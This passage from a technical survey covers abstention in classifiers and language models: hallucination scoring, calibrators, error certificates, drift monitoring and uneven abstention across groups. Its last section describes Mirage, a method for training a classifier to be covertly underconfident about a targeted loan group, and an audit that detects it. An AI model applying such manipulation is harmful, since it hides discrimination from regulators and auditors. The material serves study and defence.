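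Hallucination rates can also differ widely between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for an earlier OpenAI model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older questions. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a rate of 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% the same day. The two organisations were evidently measuring different things.

Abstaining now earns some credit in a widely used ranking. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination means one minus the hallucination rate, a right answer can score lower than an abstention. Suppose Fable replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its non-hallucination score would fall from about 43% to 40%,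 because it would have fewer abstentions and the same number of wrong answers. The weighted total would fall slightly. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

### Selective question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) believed that their paper, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, was the first in language processing to study abstention on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. The training questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions also came from SQuAD, and the other half came from one of five other collections, which included news stories and trivia.

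They then trained a second program, the *calibrator*, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used BERT's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data combined 1,600 SQuAD questions with 1,600 from an outside collection. The test used a different outside collection, because a developer can foresee some unfamiliar questions but not all. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of outside collections.

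| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after also training BERT on the outside sample | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the outside sample | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect separation of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

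The outside sample was more useful for training the calibrator than for training BERT. But most of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, and even the best one fell far short of perfect separation.

With an abstention cost of 0.3, the best calibrator's loss is 0.244 when it is 80% accurate on the inputs it answers. Using BERT's probability alone gives 0.252 at the same accuracy. Abstaining on everything gives 0.3, and answering everything gives 0.40. If the abstention cost is 0.1, a selector with 80% accuracy is worse than abstaining on everything, because 20% of its answers are wrong.

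BERT correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions and between 18% and 48% of the questions from each of the other collections. A selector that rejected every question from outside SQuAD would therefore discard many right answers, and Kamath and colleagues confirmed that an outlier detector worked poorly as a selector.

The calibrator helped most when its outside sample resembled the test questions. No sample helped much with HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over BERT's probability. Some apparent mistakes were grading errors. Kamath and colleagues checked 100 confident answers that the grader had marked wrong in one pairing of collections and judged 62% of them acceptable.

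### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that choose from a fixed list, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. The system numbers the options and reads the probability that the model gives to each number. A simple statistical model then estimates the risk that the most probable option is wrong. It uses the gap in probability between that option and the next, the number of options and, for the smaller of two language models, whether reordering the options changes the choice.

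Saeed and colleagues trained this risk score on ordinary tasks and on two outside tasks that did not appear in the test. They chose a threshold meant to keep the error rate among answered inputs at or below 10%. The statistical certificate for this limit covers only inputs like those used to set the threshold. They then tested three separately trained versions of the model on nine kinds of shifted data, for 27 tests in all. The shifted data included banking requests with 77 options, changes in how often each answer was correct, and reworded options.

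The table gives results for Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The full system adds warning signs and sometimes uses a stricter threshold for inputs far from its reference data.

| Model and basis for abstaining | Answered | Wrong among answered | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion: highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion: learned risk score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
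| 0.6 billion: full system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| 4 billion: highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion: learned risk score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| 4 billion: full system | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

Learning a risk score helped considerably, especially with the smaller model, but the full system's extra parts had little effect. Some tests had error above 10%, although the average was below it. With a target of 5%, the full system always stayed below the target, but this shows little because it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger one.

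On some tasks, the smaller model's probabilities were almost useless. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 73% on ordinary inputs but only 18% on banking requests. On banking requests and financial-news topics, even the most confident 5% of its choices were wrong 30–60% of the time, so a stricter threshold cannot make the model reliable on those tasks.

Leading models are far larger than these and may behave differently. Saeed and colleagues also tested natural and artificial shifts, not inputs chosen by an attacker to produce confident mistakes.

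### Questions with no right answer

A newer version of SQuAD includes questions that can't be answered from their passages. Kamath and colleagues tried to detect these questions from the model's low confidence. Their overall score was 53.1% with BERT's probability and 54.0% with their calibrator, only slightly better than the 48.9% from treating every question alike.

These questions look like ordinary SQuAD questions, so a method that detects unfamiliar material has little evidence to use. Training BERT on them also barely changed how well it abstained on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Detecting a missing answer is therefore a separate skill from detecting a likely mistake, at least for this model.

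Saeed and colleagues created a similar problem by removing the correct option, so that every choice was wrong. Their full system abstained on only 40% of these inputs with the smaller model and 41% with the larger one. The larger model's figure ranged from 14% to 72% across the three training runs.

The larger model did much better on a task where half the requests matched none of the listed topics but the list included "none of the above". Without fine-tuning, it chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 91% on ordinary inputs. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but giving a model an explicit way to abstain may work better than relying on a confidence threshold. DeepSeek-V3's answers about the birthday show that an explicit way to abstain isn't always enough.

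### What "out of distribution" means for a language model

The image filter's owner has the training photographs and can estimate how common an input is among them. A language model first trains on an enormous body of text and then on examples of good answers. Companies that build products on the model often can't inspect either dataset, so they can't estimate p(x) and therefore can't calculate r(x).

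It can even be hard to tell whether a single question is unusual. The riddle "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" is well known, so a model trained on much of the web has probably met some version of it, although Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may rarely have met the question in training. Having the whole training set would not be enough to tell which prompts are unusual, because most long prompts have never appeared word for word. Whether a prompt counts as familiar depends on whether we compare its wording, its topic or the facts needed to answer it.

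Researchers usually define "outside" relative to a reference set smaller than the model's full training data. Kamath and colleagues used SQuAD, although BERT had already trained on much broader text. Saeed and colleagues used four ordinary tasks. Such definitions make experiments possible, but an input outside the reference set may still be familiar to the underlying model.

A familiar kind of question can also be about an unfamiliar fact. Kalai and colleagues prove a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that closely fits that text should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This share indicates how many birthdays are missing from the text, and a model can only guess those. The result assumes that test questions follow the same distribution as training questions, so every r(x) is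 zero and the errors contribute only to e_in(x). The model can avoid these errors by abstaining more often than abstentions appear in its training text.

In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, distance from the reference data was a poor guide to errors. Ranking inputs by distance alone placed an input the model got wrong above one it got right in 54% of comparisons for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, where chance is 50%. Some distant inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions close to the reference data.

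The mixture rule compares only the overall chance of a mistake with c, so a developer can estimate that chance without defining "out of distribution". This requires a sample of real prompts with known answers, in roughly the right mixture. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on questions from SQuAD and 45% on questions from outside it. If half the questions with that probability are from outside, the chance of a mistake is 0.375, and at c = 0.3 the model should abstain. If only 10% are, the chance is 0.235, and it should answer. A calibrator trained on equal numbers of both would abstain too often in the second case.

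Later training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its probabilities were well calibrated after initial training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers, made them less well calibrated. A developer who sets a threshold on one version of a model therefore needs to check it again on the next version.

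### Not knowing and refusing

A language model may also decline a request because a *right* answer would be harmful. Chow's rule doesn't cover this case because it assigns no loss to right answers. Suppose someone asks for working malware, and a correct program would cause a loss of 5, a faulty one a loss of 0.5 and a refusal no loss. A model with a 10% chance of writing a correct program has an expected loss of 0.95 if it tries, and one with a 90% chance has an expected loss of 4.55. Both should refuse, and refusing avoids a larger expected loss for the more capable model.

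The model needs an estimate of how much harm an answer would do, which depends partly on who is asking and why. The OOD probability doesn't provide this estimate, because a harmful request can be common and plainly worded, and a strange request can be harmless.

Tests can mislead when they count safety refusals together with abstentions from uncertainty. Suppose a test defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals. A model that answers 100 harmless medical questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong has a rate of 100%. A new safety rule then makes it refuse half the questions at random, leaving 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The rate falls to 20 out of 70, or 29%, although the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, falls from 20 to 10.

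Testers can avoid this confusion by recording "I don't know" answers separately from safety refusals. They can also vary the stated penalty for mistakes. A higher penalty should make the model answer "I don't know" more often, but it should not change which harmful requests the model refuses.

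## Testing and certifying an abstaining classifier

A test of an abstaining classifier has to count both errors and abstentions. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe the two standard measures: coverage, the fraction of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. With a fixed abstention cost c, they combine into the expected loss per input:

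loss = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × c.

### Why one score can mislead

Suppose two image filters each misclassify 2% of the ordinary pictures they answer and all of the outside pictures they answer. The bold filter refers 2% of ordinary pictures and 50% of outside ones to the moderator. The cautious filter refers 20% of ordinary pictures and 95% of outside ones. The table uses c = 0.1.

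| Outside share and filter | Coverage | Selective risk | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%: bold | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.027 |
| 1%: cautious | 79.3% | 2.1% | 0.037 |
| 10%: bold | 93.2% | 7.3% | 0.074 |
| 10%: cautious | 72.5% | 2.7% | 0.047 |

The bold filter always has higher coverage and the cautious one always has lower selective risk, so you can't tell from either measure that the better choice changes at an outside share of about 3.4%. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, the relative performance of methods also depended on the outside share, as well as on how heavily each type of error was weighted and where the outside images came from.

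Testers can report three figures that don't depend on the share of outside inputs in the test data, as Franc and colleagues do in *SCOD*: the fraction of ordinary inputs accepted, the fraction of outside inputs accepted, and the selective risk on ordinary inputs. With an error rate for accepted outside inputs as well, readers can calculate the loss for any ε and c.

Narasimhan and colleagues point out that a benchmark that measures only how well a selector detects outside inputs can make the selector look worse than it is, because the benchmark counts rejecting a misclassified ordinary input as a false alarm.

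Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs produces the *risk–coverage curve*. Researchers often summarise a method by the area under this curve. Franc and colleagues showed in 2021 that the area estimates the average selective risk when coverage is chosen at random. A site owner needs a particular coverage, and a method with a smaller area may still have a higher selective risk at that coverage.

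The area also weights confident mistakes heavily. If a tester ranks 1,000 pictures from most to least confident, a mistake on the first adds about 11 times as much to the area as a mistake on the 500th. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with wrong answers as a share of *all* inputs, which reduces that ratio to two. The replacement substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Their measure still averages over every threshold, so a tester also has to calculate the loss at the threshold in use.

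Sometimes the user needs an accurate probability as well as a correct label. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the answer "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor needs to know the risk. Fisch and colleagues therefore used simulated distortions of the data to train a selector to abstain when the classifier's stated probability is unreliable. When they tested it on different distortions, it reduced their summary measure of calibration error by 18–25% compared with standard selectors.

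### The gap to a perfect ordering

The abstention threshold is easy to change, but no threshold works well if the classifier assigns high confidence to its mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure this problem in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* by comparing a selector with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one.

If a classifier is right on 90% of all inputs, this perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 90%. At 95% coverage it gives 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. The *selective classification gap* is the difference between the perfect selector's accuracy and the real one's at the same coverage. A real selector with 96% accuracy at 80% coverage therefore has a gap of four percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

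- **Noise:** the input does not determine the label, as with the nude statue.
- **Approximation:** the classifier's family is too simple.
- **Ranking:** the confidence score puts some likely mistakes above likely correct answers.
- **Sampling:** the test set is finite.
- **Training and shift:** training stopped short of the best classifier, or the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

They also state a theorem that bounds the gap by the sum of these terms. But the approximation term, as printed, is zero whenever a two-class classifier answers "yes", even if that answer is usually wrong, so the bound can fail for a poor classifier. The list is still a useful guide to what a developer might improve.

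Their experiments show that noise and approximation can matter a lot. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap averaged over all coverages was 0.107 for a Gemma 3 language model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

Rescaling confidence usually doesn't help. Suppose a network reports confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 for three pictures, and a developer rescales these to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A selector that must accept two of the three will accept the same two as before. Rescaling matters for Chow's rule with a fixed threshold, because it changes which confidences pass. It can therefore move the threshold to a better point on the curve, but it can't improve the curve.

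*Temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one number, is a partial exception because it can change the order of inputs by confidence when there are more than two classes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, dividing the logits by 3 changes the confidence of one input from 0.576 to 0.411 and that of another from 0.512 to 0.428, which reverses their order. Such reversals are rare. In their experiments, temperature scaling made confidence more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order of the inputs.

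A developer can check for ranking errors by training a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, the second network improved little on the classifier's confidence for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but much more for CIFAR-100, which has 100, and for a dataset of 196 car models.

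The gap also widened when the inputs changed. One test applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, including blur, fog and noise, and the gap grew with the severity of the corruption. In another, a classifier that looked for cancer in tissue slides had a larger gap on slides from a different hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs. But extra mistakes can also widen the gap, even if the ordering is no worse. If a selector accepts half its inputs at random, the gap is 5 points when the classifier is 95% accurate and 25 points when it is 75% accurate, although the ordering is equally useless in both cases. Whether the ordering got worse or the classifier just made more mistakes, performance at the first hospital poorly predicts performance at the second.

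### Certifying an error rate

A low error rate on a test set may be due to luck. A *certificate* is an upper limit on selective risk that holds with a chosen probability, usually 95%. The classifier's owner can compute one from labelled inputs kept out of training.

Suppose the filter accepts m of these inputs and gets k wrong. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With no mistakes, the bound u satisfies

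(1 − u)^m = 0.05.

So 59 accepted pictures without a mistake are enough to certify an error rate below 5%, and 149 are enough for 2%.

If the owner tries many thresholds and keeps the best, one of them may pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of rules tried. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so each was allowed a 0.016% chance of failure. With that correction, certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 171 accepted pictures without a mistake.

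Gogulapati tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92.9% accurate. With 1,000 held-out images and a target error rate of 5%, a selector based on the spread of the softmax probabilities answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The observed error was below the target because the bound allows for sampling error in the held-out set. Adding a feature-distance score reduced coverage to 80.6%. With only 250 held-out images, the combined score could not certify 5% error at any threshold, so that selector would have had to abstain on every image. The study used one network and no shifted images, so it is not evidence against distance scores for outside inputs.

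Researchers can also use certificates to compare scores. *When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports the coverage each score achieves at a guaranteed error rate and the area under the risk–coverage curve.

For the guarantee to hold, the owner must fix the classifier, the score and the candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out labels. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so a certificate based on ordinary pictures covers only ordinary pictures. The bold filter could be certified on ordinary pictures for an error rate just above 2%, yet 7.3% of its answers are wrong when 10% of the pictures are outside pictures. A certificate based on held-out, labeled real uploads would cover outside pictures too, but only while their share and the spammer's methods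 stayed the same.

### When a certificate is out of reach

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a selector that meets its error target will earn a certificate. If the target is at most 10% errors and the true rate is 5%, the owner needs 179 accepted, labelled inputs for an 80% chance of certification. Certifying 50 groups at once requires 450 for each group, because the owner has to divide the chance of failure among them. If the true rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, because distinguishing 9% from 10% takes a much larger sample.

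Stricter targets can also reduce coverage sharply. Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chooses which software tool to call and is right 83% of the time. They could certify 79% of its calls at a target of 80% correct, but only 17% at a target of 90%.

### Certificates after a shift

Priye and colleagues tested what happens to certificates when the mix of inputs changes. They used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are *out of scope*, meaning that they match none of the tasks the assistant supports. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the data used for certification but 18.18% of the official test set.

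They then raised the out-of-scope share to 30%. With the old thresholds, *precision* (the share of answers that were right) fell to 75.3%, below the usual target of 90%. At c = 0.1, answering now had a higher expected loss than abstaining, so the system would have done better to abstain on everything.

If the owner knows the new out-of-scope share is 30%, they can discard in-scope examples from the held-out sample until it has the same share, then choose new thresholds. The table compares this method with estimating the change using a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. The loss column uses c = 0.1.

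| Correction | Precision | Coverage | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shares | 93.5% | 45.5% | 0.084 |
| Estimated change | 86.7% | 68.7% | 0.123 |

Using the known shares restored the precision, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. This is probably partly because raising the share from 6.25% to 30% by discarding examples leaves only about a fifth of the sample. The estimated correction answered more requests but missed the target, and at this abstention cost it was worse than always abstaining.

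Reweighting cannot help if the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as when a new law redefines what counts as explicit. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold could be certified, so the system abstained on everything.

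### Why monitoring reacts late

Monitoring is slow to detect this kind of change because someone has to label answers first. Priye and colleagues' monitor labelled 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became errors, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

The image filter can publish many mistakes before a test detects a rise in its error rate. Suppose the error rate among its published pictures doubles from 2% to 4%, and moderators check a random 5% of them. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 390 checked pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then the filter has published about 7,800 pictures, including roughly 310 mistakes, compared with 156 at the old error rate. Testing every day would require more evidence, because repeated tests create more chances of a false alarm.

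Moderators' decisions on referred pictures can't replace these checks, since they don't reveal mistakes among the pictures the filter published. The owner can watch the referral rate without any labels, but the rate may not change if a spammer's pictures resemble ordinary ones. The disagreement test of Ginsberg and colleagues also works without new labels.

### An order for the checks

The owner of a deployed system can start with checks that need no new data, then use the results to design the checks that do.

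1. **Settle the costs.** The owner should set c, along with separate costs for different mistakes if necessary, and compare the filter's loss with those of always answering and always abstaining.
2. **Choose a range for the outside share.** If one filter has the lower loss throughout a plausible range, a precise estimate of ε is unnecessary. If the range runs from 1% to 10%, neither filter in the first table always wins. Choosing the cautious one wrongly adds at most 0.010 to the loss, while choosing the bold one wrongly adds up to 0.028, so the cautious one is safer.
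3. **Test on outside data that nobody used for tuning.** Several sources are better than one, and the worst result matters as well as the average. If the cautious filter catches only 60% of a new kind of outside picture, its loss at a 10% share rises from 0.047 to 0.078.
4. **Attack the whole system.** Testers should try to fool the classifier and the selector together, and also try to flood the moderators with forced abstentions.
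5. **Plan for drift.** Before launch, the owner should arrange for moderators to label a random sample of published pictures, and decide what change will trigger new certification and what the filter will do until then.

An owner who changes the selector at any step has to repeat the later steps. For example, lowering the threshold after an attack test requires a new certificate.

### Unequal abstention

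Averages can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a bank's classifier abstains on 40% of applicants from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and on 5% of everyone else. The overall abstention rate is only 8.5%, and the error rate among answered applications may be the same for both groups. But applicants from the smaller group are eight times as likely to face a delay or extra paperwork.

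Rabanser and Papernot cite 2021 work by Jones and colleagues as evidence that selective classifiers can widen disparities between groups. They recommend reporting the sources of the gap separately for each group and recording what happens to people after the classifier abstains. A fixed c can understate the harm to those people, because it usually measures the institution's loss from an abstention, and the applicant may lose much more.

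Certifying each group separately prevents a low average error rate from hiding a high rate in one group, but the classifier may then abstain on every input from some groups. Priye and colleagues found this with HWU64, a collection of requests in 18 everyday scenarios. Merging classes of request from different scenarios makes certification easier, but the certificate then applies to the combination rather than to each scenario. Forbidding such mergers reduced coverage by 17–25 percentage points, and some scenarios still had no certified group.

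### Abstention as a pretext

An institution can also abstain on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its classifier "uncertain" about them, then sends them through a review so burdensome that many give up, which leaves few rejections for regulators to see.

A classifier can easily be trained to be underconfident about a chosen group. The *Mirage* method trains the classifier normally on most people, but for the targeted group it trains the classifier to give the right label only slightly more probability than the others. On a loan dataset, the target was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. Mirage pushed the classifier's confidence for this group towards about 60%, but its accuracy for them was 93.6% before and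 93.7% after, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the change.

The manipulation does leave a trace, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time should not report 60% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that looks for this mismatch:

1. The lender commits cryptographically to its model, so it cannot switch to another one for the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled examples, and the lender runs the model on them.
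3. The protocol groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
4. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows whether every difference is within a set limit, without revealing the model.

Before the manipulation, the loan model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the average difference was 2.9 points, and the difference at the confidence level Mirage targeted was 11 points.

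The proof takes 0.42 seconds per loan application, or about seven minutes for 1,000. For a much larger network that estimates age from face photographs, the reported figures are 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per picture, so checking 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because confidence scores can be inaccurate for innocent reasons, such as a change in the applicants. The audit can also miss manipulation if its examples include too few people from the targeted group. Even with enough examples, a lender might pass by making the classifier overconfident about other people who receive the same confidence score, which would offset its underconfidence about the targeted group. Comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each group would make this harder. Auditors would also need to examine the abstention threshold and the review process, because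 a lender with accurate confidence scores could still set a stricter threshold for some applicants or make their reviews unreasonably slow.
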